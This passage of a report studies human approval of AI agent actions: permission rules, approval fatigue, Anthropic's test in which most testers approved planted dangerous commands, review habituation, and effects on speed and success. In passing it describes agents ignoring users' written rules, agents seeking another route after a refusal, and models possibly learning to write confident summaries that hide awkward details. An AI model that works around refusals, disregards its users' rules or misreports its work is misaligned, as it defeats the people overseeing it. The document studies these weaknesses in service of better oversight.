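This explains why the rules didn't help much, but not why they did worse than no rules. When an "ask" rule triggered a request, participants saw the same description of the action as the first group, yet they were much more likely to approve it. The number of requests can't be the reason, because the automated-review group received about as many and approved far fewer.

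Selection could explain part of this result, because people strongly opposed to an action may have chosen "never", leaving only more tolerant participants to receive a request. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, participants still approved 133 of 230, or 58%. The result also doesn't depend on the 19 participants whom Yan recruited later for the standing-rules group alone. Without them, the gap between that group and the group asked to approve each action was 25.0 points. Perhaps people who have just set a rule feel they have already been careful, but the study can't test this.

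The 133 approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, because Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user would want it. Even in the group that approved each action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, and many real travellers would welcome it. Participants also had none of their own money or data at risk. Still, some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the task. They had answered "never" to questions about certain kinds of action, but when 56 such actions came up under an "ask" rule, they approved 24.

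Broad categories made it hard to commit to a rule. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user had requested. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. This was reasonable, because they couldn't have known that no useful request would come up, but it left them to make the decision later.

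Developers who write rules for coding agents seem to make the opposite mistake. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which is close to allowing everything. The difference may be partly because Yan's participants set their rules before anything had interrupted them, while developers often write rules to stop repeated approval requests.

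The choices on the screen also encourage broad rules. In the Codex example, the user could approve the script and choose not to see further requests for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A decision about one word in one file would then cover every later edit made with that command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that such clicks only widen an agent's permissions, and that no system it examined has a principled way to narrow them. The owner could narrow permissions herself by giving each rule an expiry date.

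Even a well-chosen rule needs reliable enforcement. Many users write their rules into an instruction file that the agent reads. This is only a request to the agent, and in 56 of the 290 file-damage reports the agent failed to follow an instruction. In some of these the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. A rule that the harness enforces is safer, but the harness has to recognise which actions it covers. Yan built software that sorts tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. (The experiment used fixed categories, so these errors didn't affect it.)

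Rules about specific things are easier to enforce than rules about kinds of behaviour. "Never open the folder with the customer database" applies whichever command the agent uses, and the file system can check it exactly, whereas "Never access private information" requires a judgement each time about what is private.

Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in people's answers and propose narrower rules. If the shop's owner always approves emails to her accountant, the software could offer to allow those and keep asking about other recipients. Salerno and colleagues are more sceptical about learning from past approvals, because people often click "allow" out of habit or under time pressure. Yan's proposal does have the user confirm the rule, which helps if the owner thinks about it for longer than she thought about the approvals. The software should therefore probably suggest rules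 when she isn't busy.

### What a refusal covers

It also matters how much a refusal covers. If the owner refuses an email to all 4,000 customers, she may object to this recipient list or to sending any email today. If she can only click "no", the agent can't tell which she meant, and it will normally look for another way to finish its task.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent that is refused access to a password file could still get the password elsewhere, so the user might instead forbid anything that requires the password.

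Some systems already accept more than a yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or hand control back to the human, who can change the details of the action or add information before it runs. The shop's owner could then replace the list of 4,000 customers with the 300 who have open orders. If she could only refuse, the agent would have to guess what she objected to.

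## What repeated requests do to the reviewer

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the one-action rule, this means that the detection rate *d* falls as the agent makes more requests.

### Earlier research

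*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces the idea to a 1948 study by the psychologist N. H. Mackworth, which showed that people become worse at monitoring the longer they do it. It also mentions the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after several false ones.

Later research looked at people who supervise machines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does alone, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

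*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that security researchers were already writing about approval fatigue, and Yan cites work on "consent fatigue" among people who face constant privacy notices.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes automation bias, or excessive trust in the agent, from decision fatigue, which comes from repeated approval requests and may lead reviewers to disengage. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. A break might restore a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't help one who trusts the agent too much or has lost those skills.

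The decline can be fairly mild. Zhang and colleagues use a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of true cases the radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the largest test of agent approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester said yes.

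The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that it would have allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was defending a product change here, as it was with its rejection figures for plans. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

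The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

It also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary requests. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission requests, most of them probably harmless. If the testers refused ordinary requests at that rate, those who saw the dangerous command late were hardly more likely to refuse it than any other request.

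On the other hand, the test realistically placed one bad request among many routine ones, whereas half of all requests in the interface study by Hossain and colleagues were bad.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, readily accepted on his blog that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that its automated reviewer can withstand attacks.

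### How much is fatigue

Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early missed it 83% of the time. If all the testers had done as well, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, catching about 36 of the 910 they missed. So if the early testers were fresh, fatigue explains only about 4% of the misses, and an operator who eliminated it would still have reviewers who miss most dangerous commands.

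*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people detected few of the defects in a coding agent's work, even though the study was too short for much fatigue to build up. The 36 participants each worked with the agent on six Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent about it.

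In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 cases (28%). They then saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). Fatigue would be expected to lower this rate over the session. The rate may have risen because the feedback made people more careful, or because they got used to the tasks.

In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

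Even one success may also make people less careful. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. All of this concerns finished code. A reviewer judging a single command, with less information and less time, might do worse.

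Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to reliably make people careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without a close look were about 2.8 times those of the other developers, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't itself make people careless. Developers in safety-critical settings also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

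### The 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a user has a 54% chance of approving all of any 20 consecutive requests, if the answers are independent. Such long runs of approvals make it easy for a habit to form, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Many users turn off the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of active command-line users with a rule allowing some shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of these users allowed all shell commands.

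For some actions this is a reasonable response. If the web shop's owner catches only 5% of bad actions, a request about a file edit (*p* = 1%, *L* = $20) avoids one cent of expected loss and costs her $0.50 of time. But a request about a bulk email (*p* = 2%, *L* = $5,000) avoids $5 of expected loss, ten times its cost, and bypass mode removes that request as well. So an operator who asks about edits risks losing the requests about emails too.

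### Habituation or earned trust

People might also approve more because the agent has proved reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish this from habituation, in which reviewers get used to saying yes and check less. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that someone has to review before they are added. In their data, 400 people reviewed agent-written pull requests over seven months in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

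The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, and 28% became less approving. The change was specific to agents. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's pull requests in the same codebases. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier work does not obviously explain the change.

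Yu, Jia and colleagues found that comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly. The median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to longer queues rather than longer reading. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload best fits the evidence.

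The comments are weak evidence for this, because reviewers mostly comment when they find a problem. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Reviewers with good reason to trust an agent may also sensibly check less. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

Their one argument against that explanation is that a reviewer's approval rate followed the number of reviews that person had done more closely than it followed the date, whereas better models should have affected everyone at about the same time. But review count and date are hard to separate, since each person's count rises over time. Reviewers could also have learned with experience to give the agents better instructions, which would improve the code.

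*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up paper by the same first author, makes habituation look less certain. It confirms the rise in approval but describes it as small. In later reviews, the comments that people still wrote were as specific as before and as likely to call for a change, which is a little surprising if they had stopped reading carefully. The paper suggests that the cleanest test would be to count defects found after approval, which the dataset doesn't include.

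Habituation over months would also differ from fatigue within a session. A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but someone who has learned over six months that the agent is usually right will probably still have the habit the next morning.

### When each request weakens the next

If every request lowers the detection rate for the ones that follow, the agent should count that as a cost of asking, which the one-action rule leaves out. Let *d*ₖ be the detection rate at the *k*-th request. The agent should then use that request only if

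*p* × *d*ₖ × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V* + *H*.

The new term *H* is the harm an extra request does to later ones. The extra request pushes each of them one place back in the queue, where detection is lower. *H* is the sum, over all later requests, of the fall in detection times the expected loss at stake (*p* × *L*). If detection never falls, *H* is zero and the original rule applies.

Suppose a session has 10 risky actions with an expected loss of $100 each and 90 routine ones with an expected loss of $1 each. Suppose also that the reviewer's detection rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment.

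| What the agent asks about | Loss prevented, risky actions | Loss prevented, routine actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten risky actions only | $170.00 | $0 | $170.00 |
| All 100, with the risky ones straight after the 50th request | $50.00 | $10.50 | $60.50 |
| All 100, with the risky ones first | $170.00 | $9.30 | $179.30 |

Asking about everything can therefore prevent only about a third as much loss as asking about the ten risky actions alone, even before counting the reviewer's time. The order of the requests causes all of this difference. If the risky actions come first, the routine requests don't weaken the review of those actions, though they prevent very little additional loss.

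An agent often can't take the risky actions first. In the web shop, the agent has to edit the pages before it can deploy them, so the five outside calls come at the end. If the owner has just answered 45 requests about edits, she has little attention left for the emails and deletions. She would do better to let the edits run without asking her, or to approve them as one batch and take a break before the outside calls.

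In practice, detection probably falls gradually rather than all at once after the 50th request. If it falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. One extra request before the ten risky actions then lowers detection enough to cost 0.0024 × $1,000, or $2.40. If the request takes the reviewer six seconds ($0.10) and she never refuses a wanted action, the agent would ask under the original rule about any action with an expected loss above about $0.60. Adding the $2.40 raises that threshold to about $15.

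The answer depends on how steep the decline is. On the radiologists' curve, asking only about the ten risky actions would prevent about $773 in losses, and asking about all 100, with the risky ones after the 50th, would prevent about $779. With such a mild decline, the main reason not to ask about routine actions is to save the reviewer's time. If the decline in Anthropic's experiment mostly reflects differences between testers, *H* could be close to zero, and fewer requests would then save time without making reviewers more alert.

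### Turan's simulation

Turan (2026) used a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to find out how many actions an agent should send to a human reviewer who gets tired. He collected 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Software rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

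The reviewer was fully reliable up to a certain number of requests, which Turan calls capacity. Each further request lowered reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, a reviewer who received all 125 actions would judge roughly the last 35 with 20% reliability.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending everything |
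|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An agent is safest when it asks for approval of some actions but not all. If it asks too rarely, dangerous actions run without review, and a reviewer who gets too many requests approves them anyway.

Turan says this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed and is not a finding about real people. If the reviewer's reliability never changed, sending them more actions would never let more danger through. The simulation estimates how much difference the peak might make under one set of assumptions.

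The best shares, 64% to 72%, would not carry over to ordinary work either. Two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, whereas only a few per cent of the web shop's 200 calls are risky. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, while Anthropic's early testers caught 17%. He accepts that real people make mistakes even when fresh, and proposes a study to measure the curve on actual reviewers.

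Another difficulty raised in his paper is that reviewers may disagree about what counts as dangerous. He had a language model play three roles and label the actions in each. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. If real reviewers differ as much, the same person could have a high detection rate by one company's standards and a low one by another's.

### Interfaces or people

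Reviewers can miss most dangerous commands even when fresh. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the fault lies with how companies build and deploy agents rather than with the reviewers. Vendors tell users to check the agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it well.

The argument begins with the user having to both pursue their own goal and supervise the agent. To judge a request properly, they need to remember the plan, follow what the agent has done so far, understand the tool and foresee the consequences. The information they need is scattered through a record that grows faster than they can read it, and their own work stops until they press the "approve" button. Under these conditions, most people will fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation.

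Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the damage builds up and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do a task get less practice at it and become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. Their approvals could then make the agent worse too. If a developer trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the awkward details. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not demonstrate it.

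They recommend several changes for developers:

- Limit in advance what the agent may do alone, and keep requests for decisions that need human judgement.
- Present a finished unit of work as one batch, so that the reviewer can see how the changes fit together.
- Let software check whatever doesn't need judgement.
- At important moments, make the reviewer think before answering, for example by asking what assumption the approval depends on.

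Companies that use agents should schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also stop rewarding people for how much work they approve.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but some of the evidence supports it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a better display greatly raised the detection rate with the same type of reviewer. The paper's argument has a harder time explaining why participants in the Python study missed hidden defects. They had the requirements, the code and a place to test it, but many still stopped too early. Showing them their results may have helped, but that is feedback on their judgement, not a better display of the agent's work.

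A company can give reviewers similar feedback by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. For example, the harness could occasionally show the shop's owner a request to delete this year's orders, block the deletion whatever she answers, and, if she approved it, tell her afterwards that the request was a test. This would measure her detection rate and might also keep her alert, because bad requests would be less rare. But planted requests also use up reviewers' attention, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

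Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that no interface alone will eliminate approval fatigue in long sessions, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder. Many users will probably switch those designs off if they can, as many already do with ordinary permission requests.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same weakness and moved routine approvals from people to software. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is slightly at odds with an experiment in which even the early testers missed five in six dangerous commands. It may still be right, because someone who answers two requests a day about a system they know well is in a very different position from those testers. The experiment didn't test anyone in that position.

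## How approval affects speed and task success

Pausing for approval delays the work, but the reviewer's answer may correct it. An operator should estimate these two effects separately, because the delay depends on how quickly somebody answers, while the correction depends on what the reviewer knows that the agent doesn't.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the web shop's agent stops at each approval request until the owner answers. The wait is 20 seconds if she is at her desk and 15 minutes if she is in and out of meetings. Most of those 15 minutes pass before she sees the request.

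| Requests | Total wait at 20 seconds each | Total wait at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 minutes | 50 hours |
| 50 | 17 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 5 | under 2 minutes | 75 minutes |

The agent's own work might also take about 17 minutes, assuming five seconds per call. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports this as the typical gap between steps for Microsoft's web-browsing agent. Fifty quick answers would therefore double the session's length, and fifty slow ones would stretch it to almost 13 hours.

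If the owner is often away, asking less often saves far more time than making each request quicker to read. Saving ten seconds on each of 50 requests shortens the session by about eight minutes, whereas asking five times instead of 50 shortens it by more than 11 hours. At night, a single request can delay the agent by nine hours if it asks at 11 p.m. and the owner looks at 8 a.m. Anthropic mentions that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and gets finished work by morning, which would be impossible if the agents needed approvals along the way.

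### Batching, and working while waiting

An agent can avoid much of this delay without giving up review by batching its requests. At 15 minutes per answer, approving the 45 edits one by one takes more than 11 hours. If the agent presents them together, it waits 15 minutes for the owner, who then spends perhaps another 15 reading. A second batch for the five outside calls adds a little over a quarter of an hour. The two batches take about 47 minutes in total, compared with 12.5 hours for approving all 50 actions one by one.

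With batching, the owner finds mistakes later. If the agent misreads the price format in its first edit, it may repeat the mistake in the other 44. But redoing all 45 edits takes the agent about four minutes, so batching is still much faster. Batching would be less worthwhile if each step took an hour or used expensive computing time.

The agent can also continue with other work while it waits, so that the request delays the session only if the answer arrives after that work is done. If the agent drafts the customer email and asks for approval five minutes into a 17-minute session, it has 12 minutes of other work left, and a 15-minute wait delays the finish by three minutes. If it asks at the end, the same wait delays the finish by 15 minutes.

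When the remaining work depends on the answer, the agent can assume a yes and continue in a copy it can discard. Claude Code users approve nearly all single requests, so this guess would usually be right for those, but wrong much more often for plans. A wrong guess wastes computing but little time, because the agent would otherwise be idle.

People make the same choice when they control the pace themselves. For *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. The researcher can run the plan one step at a time or all at once. One participant ran everything at once to work in parallel with the agent. Two others went step by step because a mistake in an early step would have wasted the later ones.

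The owner can also use the waiting time. Many of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI in a one-hour study wanted to run it in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. Some then found it hard to tell what the agent had done while they were away. Two preferred several questions per interruption, which is another reason to batch requests.

### When asking saves time

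Approval can also shorten a task if it catches a mistake early. This may be why confirming at intermediate points saved time in *When Should Users Check?*. Agents can spend a long time on tasks they fail. In tests of Magentic-UI without a human, the median time was 114 seconds for successful web tasks and 237 seconds for failed ones.

If a failed session in the web shop takes three hours to fix and each approval request takes 20 seconds to answer, fifty requests per session save time on average if they prevent a failure in more than about 9% of sessions. For five requests, the threshold is only about 1%. If each answer takes 15 minutes, the threshold for five requests rises to 42%, and fifty requests can never save time because the waiting takes longer than the repair.

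### Studies in which people raised success

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, which was also GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

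The user could comment on the agent's plan, help when the agent asked, and supply an answer if the agent gave none. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that a little user involvement can achieve a lot.

However, the user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers tuned the user's instructions so that it rarely revealed the correct answer to the agent, but this didn't prevent the user from giving that answer itself. Up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained could therefore come from the user answering questions the agent had given up on.

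In a second version, the user had no plan but ran on o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. Success rose to 42.6%, a gain of about 20 questions, although the agent asked for help in only about seven (4.3% of tasks). Most of the gain must therefore have come from comments on plans, answers the user supplied, or chance. When o4-mini powered the agent itself, with no user, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. Using a stronger model for the user apparently helped about as much as using one for the agent.

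The study with 12 real users is less encouraging because about half the attempts went wrong even though a person was supervising. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found errors in ten of twelve answers about aquarium passes, one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, and five of ten to collect recipes. The agent didn't try the same tasks alone, so the study can't show whether the users helped.

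*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain. CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each proposed step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. Users can pause the agent, do some steps themselves and hand control back. Three of the paper's authors acted as users on 27 web tasks.

| Agent | Agent alone | Agent with a person | Person alone | Steps taken by the person, with the agent |
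|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 89% | 1.1 of 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 4% | 81% | 89% | 4.2 of 8.9 |

When the people worked alone, they needed 9.9 steps per task and succeeded on 89% of tasks. With GPT-4o, they took far fewer steps themselves and succeeded on 95%, a difference of less than two tasks out of 27. With the weak agent, they did worse than they had alone. These people knew the system well, and Ou and colleagues counted steps but not the time people spent watching.

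CowPilot's five-second window is a quick form of approval when someone is watching. Applied to all 200 of the web shop's calls, it would add at most 17 minutes, however long the owner was away. But any bad call made while she was away would go through, so the window suits low-stakes actions, such as a click on a web page, better than an email to 4,000 customers.

Feng and colleagues did not measure task success in their study of Cocoa, although it is sometimes cited alongside these two as evidence that people improve an agent's performance. Sixteen researchers worked on their own projects with Cocoa and with an ordinary chat window, both connected to the same GPT-4o agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about equally useful. They spent 34% of the session inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat window. A person was in charge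 in both versions, so the study compares two ways of involving people and provides little evidence about whether to involve them at all.

None of these studies measures the effect of approval alone. People also added information, rewrote plans, did steps themselves and sometimes answered the question, all of which help more than just approving or rejecting an action. Operators who want the gains in these studies therefore need to let reviewers change the agent's work as well as block it.

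More human involvement doesn't necessarily improve results either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They also cite Collaborative Gym, a test environment in which collaboration improved agents' results, although 65% of the cases with real users contained communication errors.

### Whether the gains last with stronger agents

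All three systems used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. The better the agent, the fewer failures are left for a person to fix. If the agent alone succeeds in a share *q* of tasks, the person rescues a share *r* of its failures and spoils a share *w* of its successes, the success rate with the person is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r* − *q* × *w*.

In the Magentic-UI test with the human-written plans, the agent's success rate without help, *q*, was 0.303. If the user spoiled nothing, the user's help rescued 31% of the failures, which added 22 points. By July 2025, the leading system on GAIA scored 80%. Rescuing 31% of its failures would add only 6 points, and that gain would disappear if the user spoiled 8% of the tasks the agent would have got right, for example by insisting on a mistaken change to the plan.

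The rescue rate will also change. The mistakes that remain may be harder for a person to spot, which would lower *r*. But people also supply information that no model can know without being told. One Magentic-UI participant, for example, wanted a restaurant finder to ask about budget and diet. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a better agent should need fewer of those.

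People also give better agents harder tasks, so the share of failures may not shrink as agents improve. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

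This is good evidence that people still take part in long tasks with 2026 models, but weaker evidence that the tasks need their help to succeed. Someone who intervenes usually doesn't find out whether the agent would have recovered alone. If every intervention was necessary, more than half of those successful tasks would have failed without help, but if many were only convenient, far fewer would have failed. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention can also be a hint or a correction, so an operator can't use the figure to decide how many approval requests to keep.

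OpenAI's figures come from ordinary use, where researchers choose when to step in. A controlled test would instead give the same 2026 agent the same long tasks with and without a person, and record the success rate and the person's time.

### Less oversight and more success at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study appears to show the opposite, with people supervising less and getting better results. Experienced users gave the agent full auto-approval about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted it more. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

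Anthropic released stronger models during those months, and a better model both succeeds more often and gives people less reason to step in, so the trend doesn't show that stepping back caused the success. As an invented example, suppose approval always adds 5 percentage points to the success rate. In August, the model succeeds 35% of the time with approval and would succeed 30% of the time alone. By December, a better model succeeds 70% of the time and nobody approves anything. The success rate has doubled while approval disappeared, even though it would have been 75% with approval.

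The internal figure for interventions is also an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Claude decided both which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. Anthropic gives no success rates, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Staff may also have become better at giving instructions.

Comparing different tasks at one moment can mislead in the opposite direction. On Anthropic's API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, supervised work will look more successful even if supervision does nothing.

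How long agents run alone is also a poor measure of success. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Long turns show that some users let the agent continue, but in the Magentic-UI tests, failed tasks ran longer than successful ones.

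Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar case. The claim may well be true, but all three companies sell AI systems, and the internal figures can't establish it.

### The claim of 25% more pull requests

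Anthropic also says that users at business customers that have adopted auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say in the announcement whether it compared these users with other developers or with their own earlier work, or whether it adjusted for other factors.

The difference between the two comparisons could be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company. Even before they took up AI coding tools, early adopters were submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than the others. If the people who switch to auto mode are also the most productive or enthusiastic, they could easily ship 25% more even if auto mode had no effect.

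The time spent on approvals probably can't explain the whole difference. A developer who answers 50 requests a day at 20 seconds each spends 17 minutes on them, or 3.5% of an eight-hour day. Auto mode might still produce a 25% gain if agents often sit idle while developers are away, or if each interruption takes up much more of a developer's time than the 20 seconds spent answering. A company could test this by switching teams to auto mode in random order and comparing them with teams that haven't switched yet.

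### Review as the bottleneck

Even if agents produce more when nobody approves their individual actions, someone may still have to approve the result. At Adobe and Nuro, engineers receive finished pull requests from agents that run in auto mode. Reviewers are then interrupted less often but have more finished work to check.

For example, suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If submissions rise by 25%, the team merges only 10% more than before, and the backlog grows by 15 pull requests a week. After ten weeks, 150 are waiting, and a new one waits nearly a week and a half for review.

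Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

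The company kept up mainly by using less human review per change:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra pull requests with only a click. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes without a human reviewer.

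Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework probably doesn't explain the delay. But pull requests weren't randomly assigned to be AI-written, and the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that adjusting for size missed.

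How much AI contributed to the increase in output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests, compared with the raw 2.09. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

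The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise as human review declined. This does not show that the missing reviews were of little use, because an undone change is a crude sign of a defect and the company may have stopped reviewing the safest changes first. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

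A pull request can be merged quickly without being reviewed well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review, and that they were closed faster than other kinds. When the contributor had no established role in the code, merging took less than a day on average. An operator who measures only speed would count this as a success, so any evaluation of an approval system should also include how many changes a person examined.

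## Agents that decide when to ask

So far, the operator has mostly decided when the agent must stop and ask, by setting a rule such as "ask before every customer email". Alternatively, the agent can decide at each step. It estimates how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, and asks when the risk seems too high. In learning to defer, a separate component trained on a person's past answers makes a similar choice.

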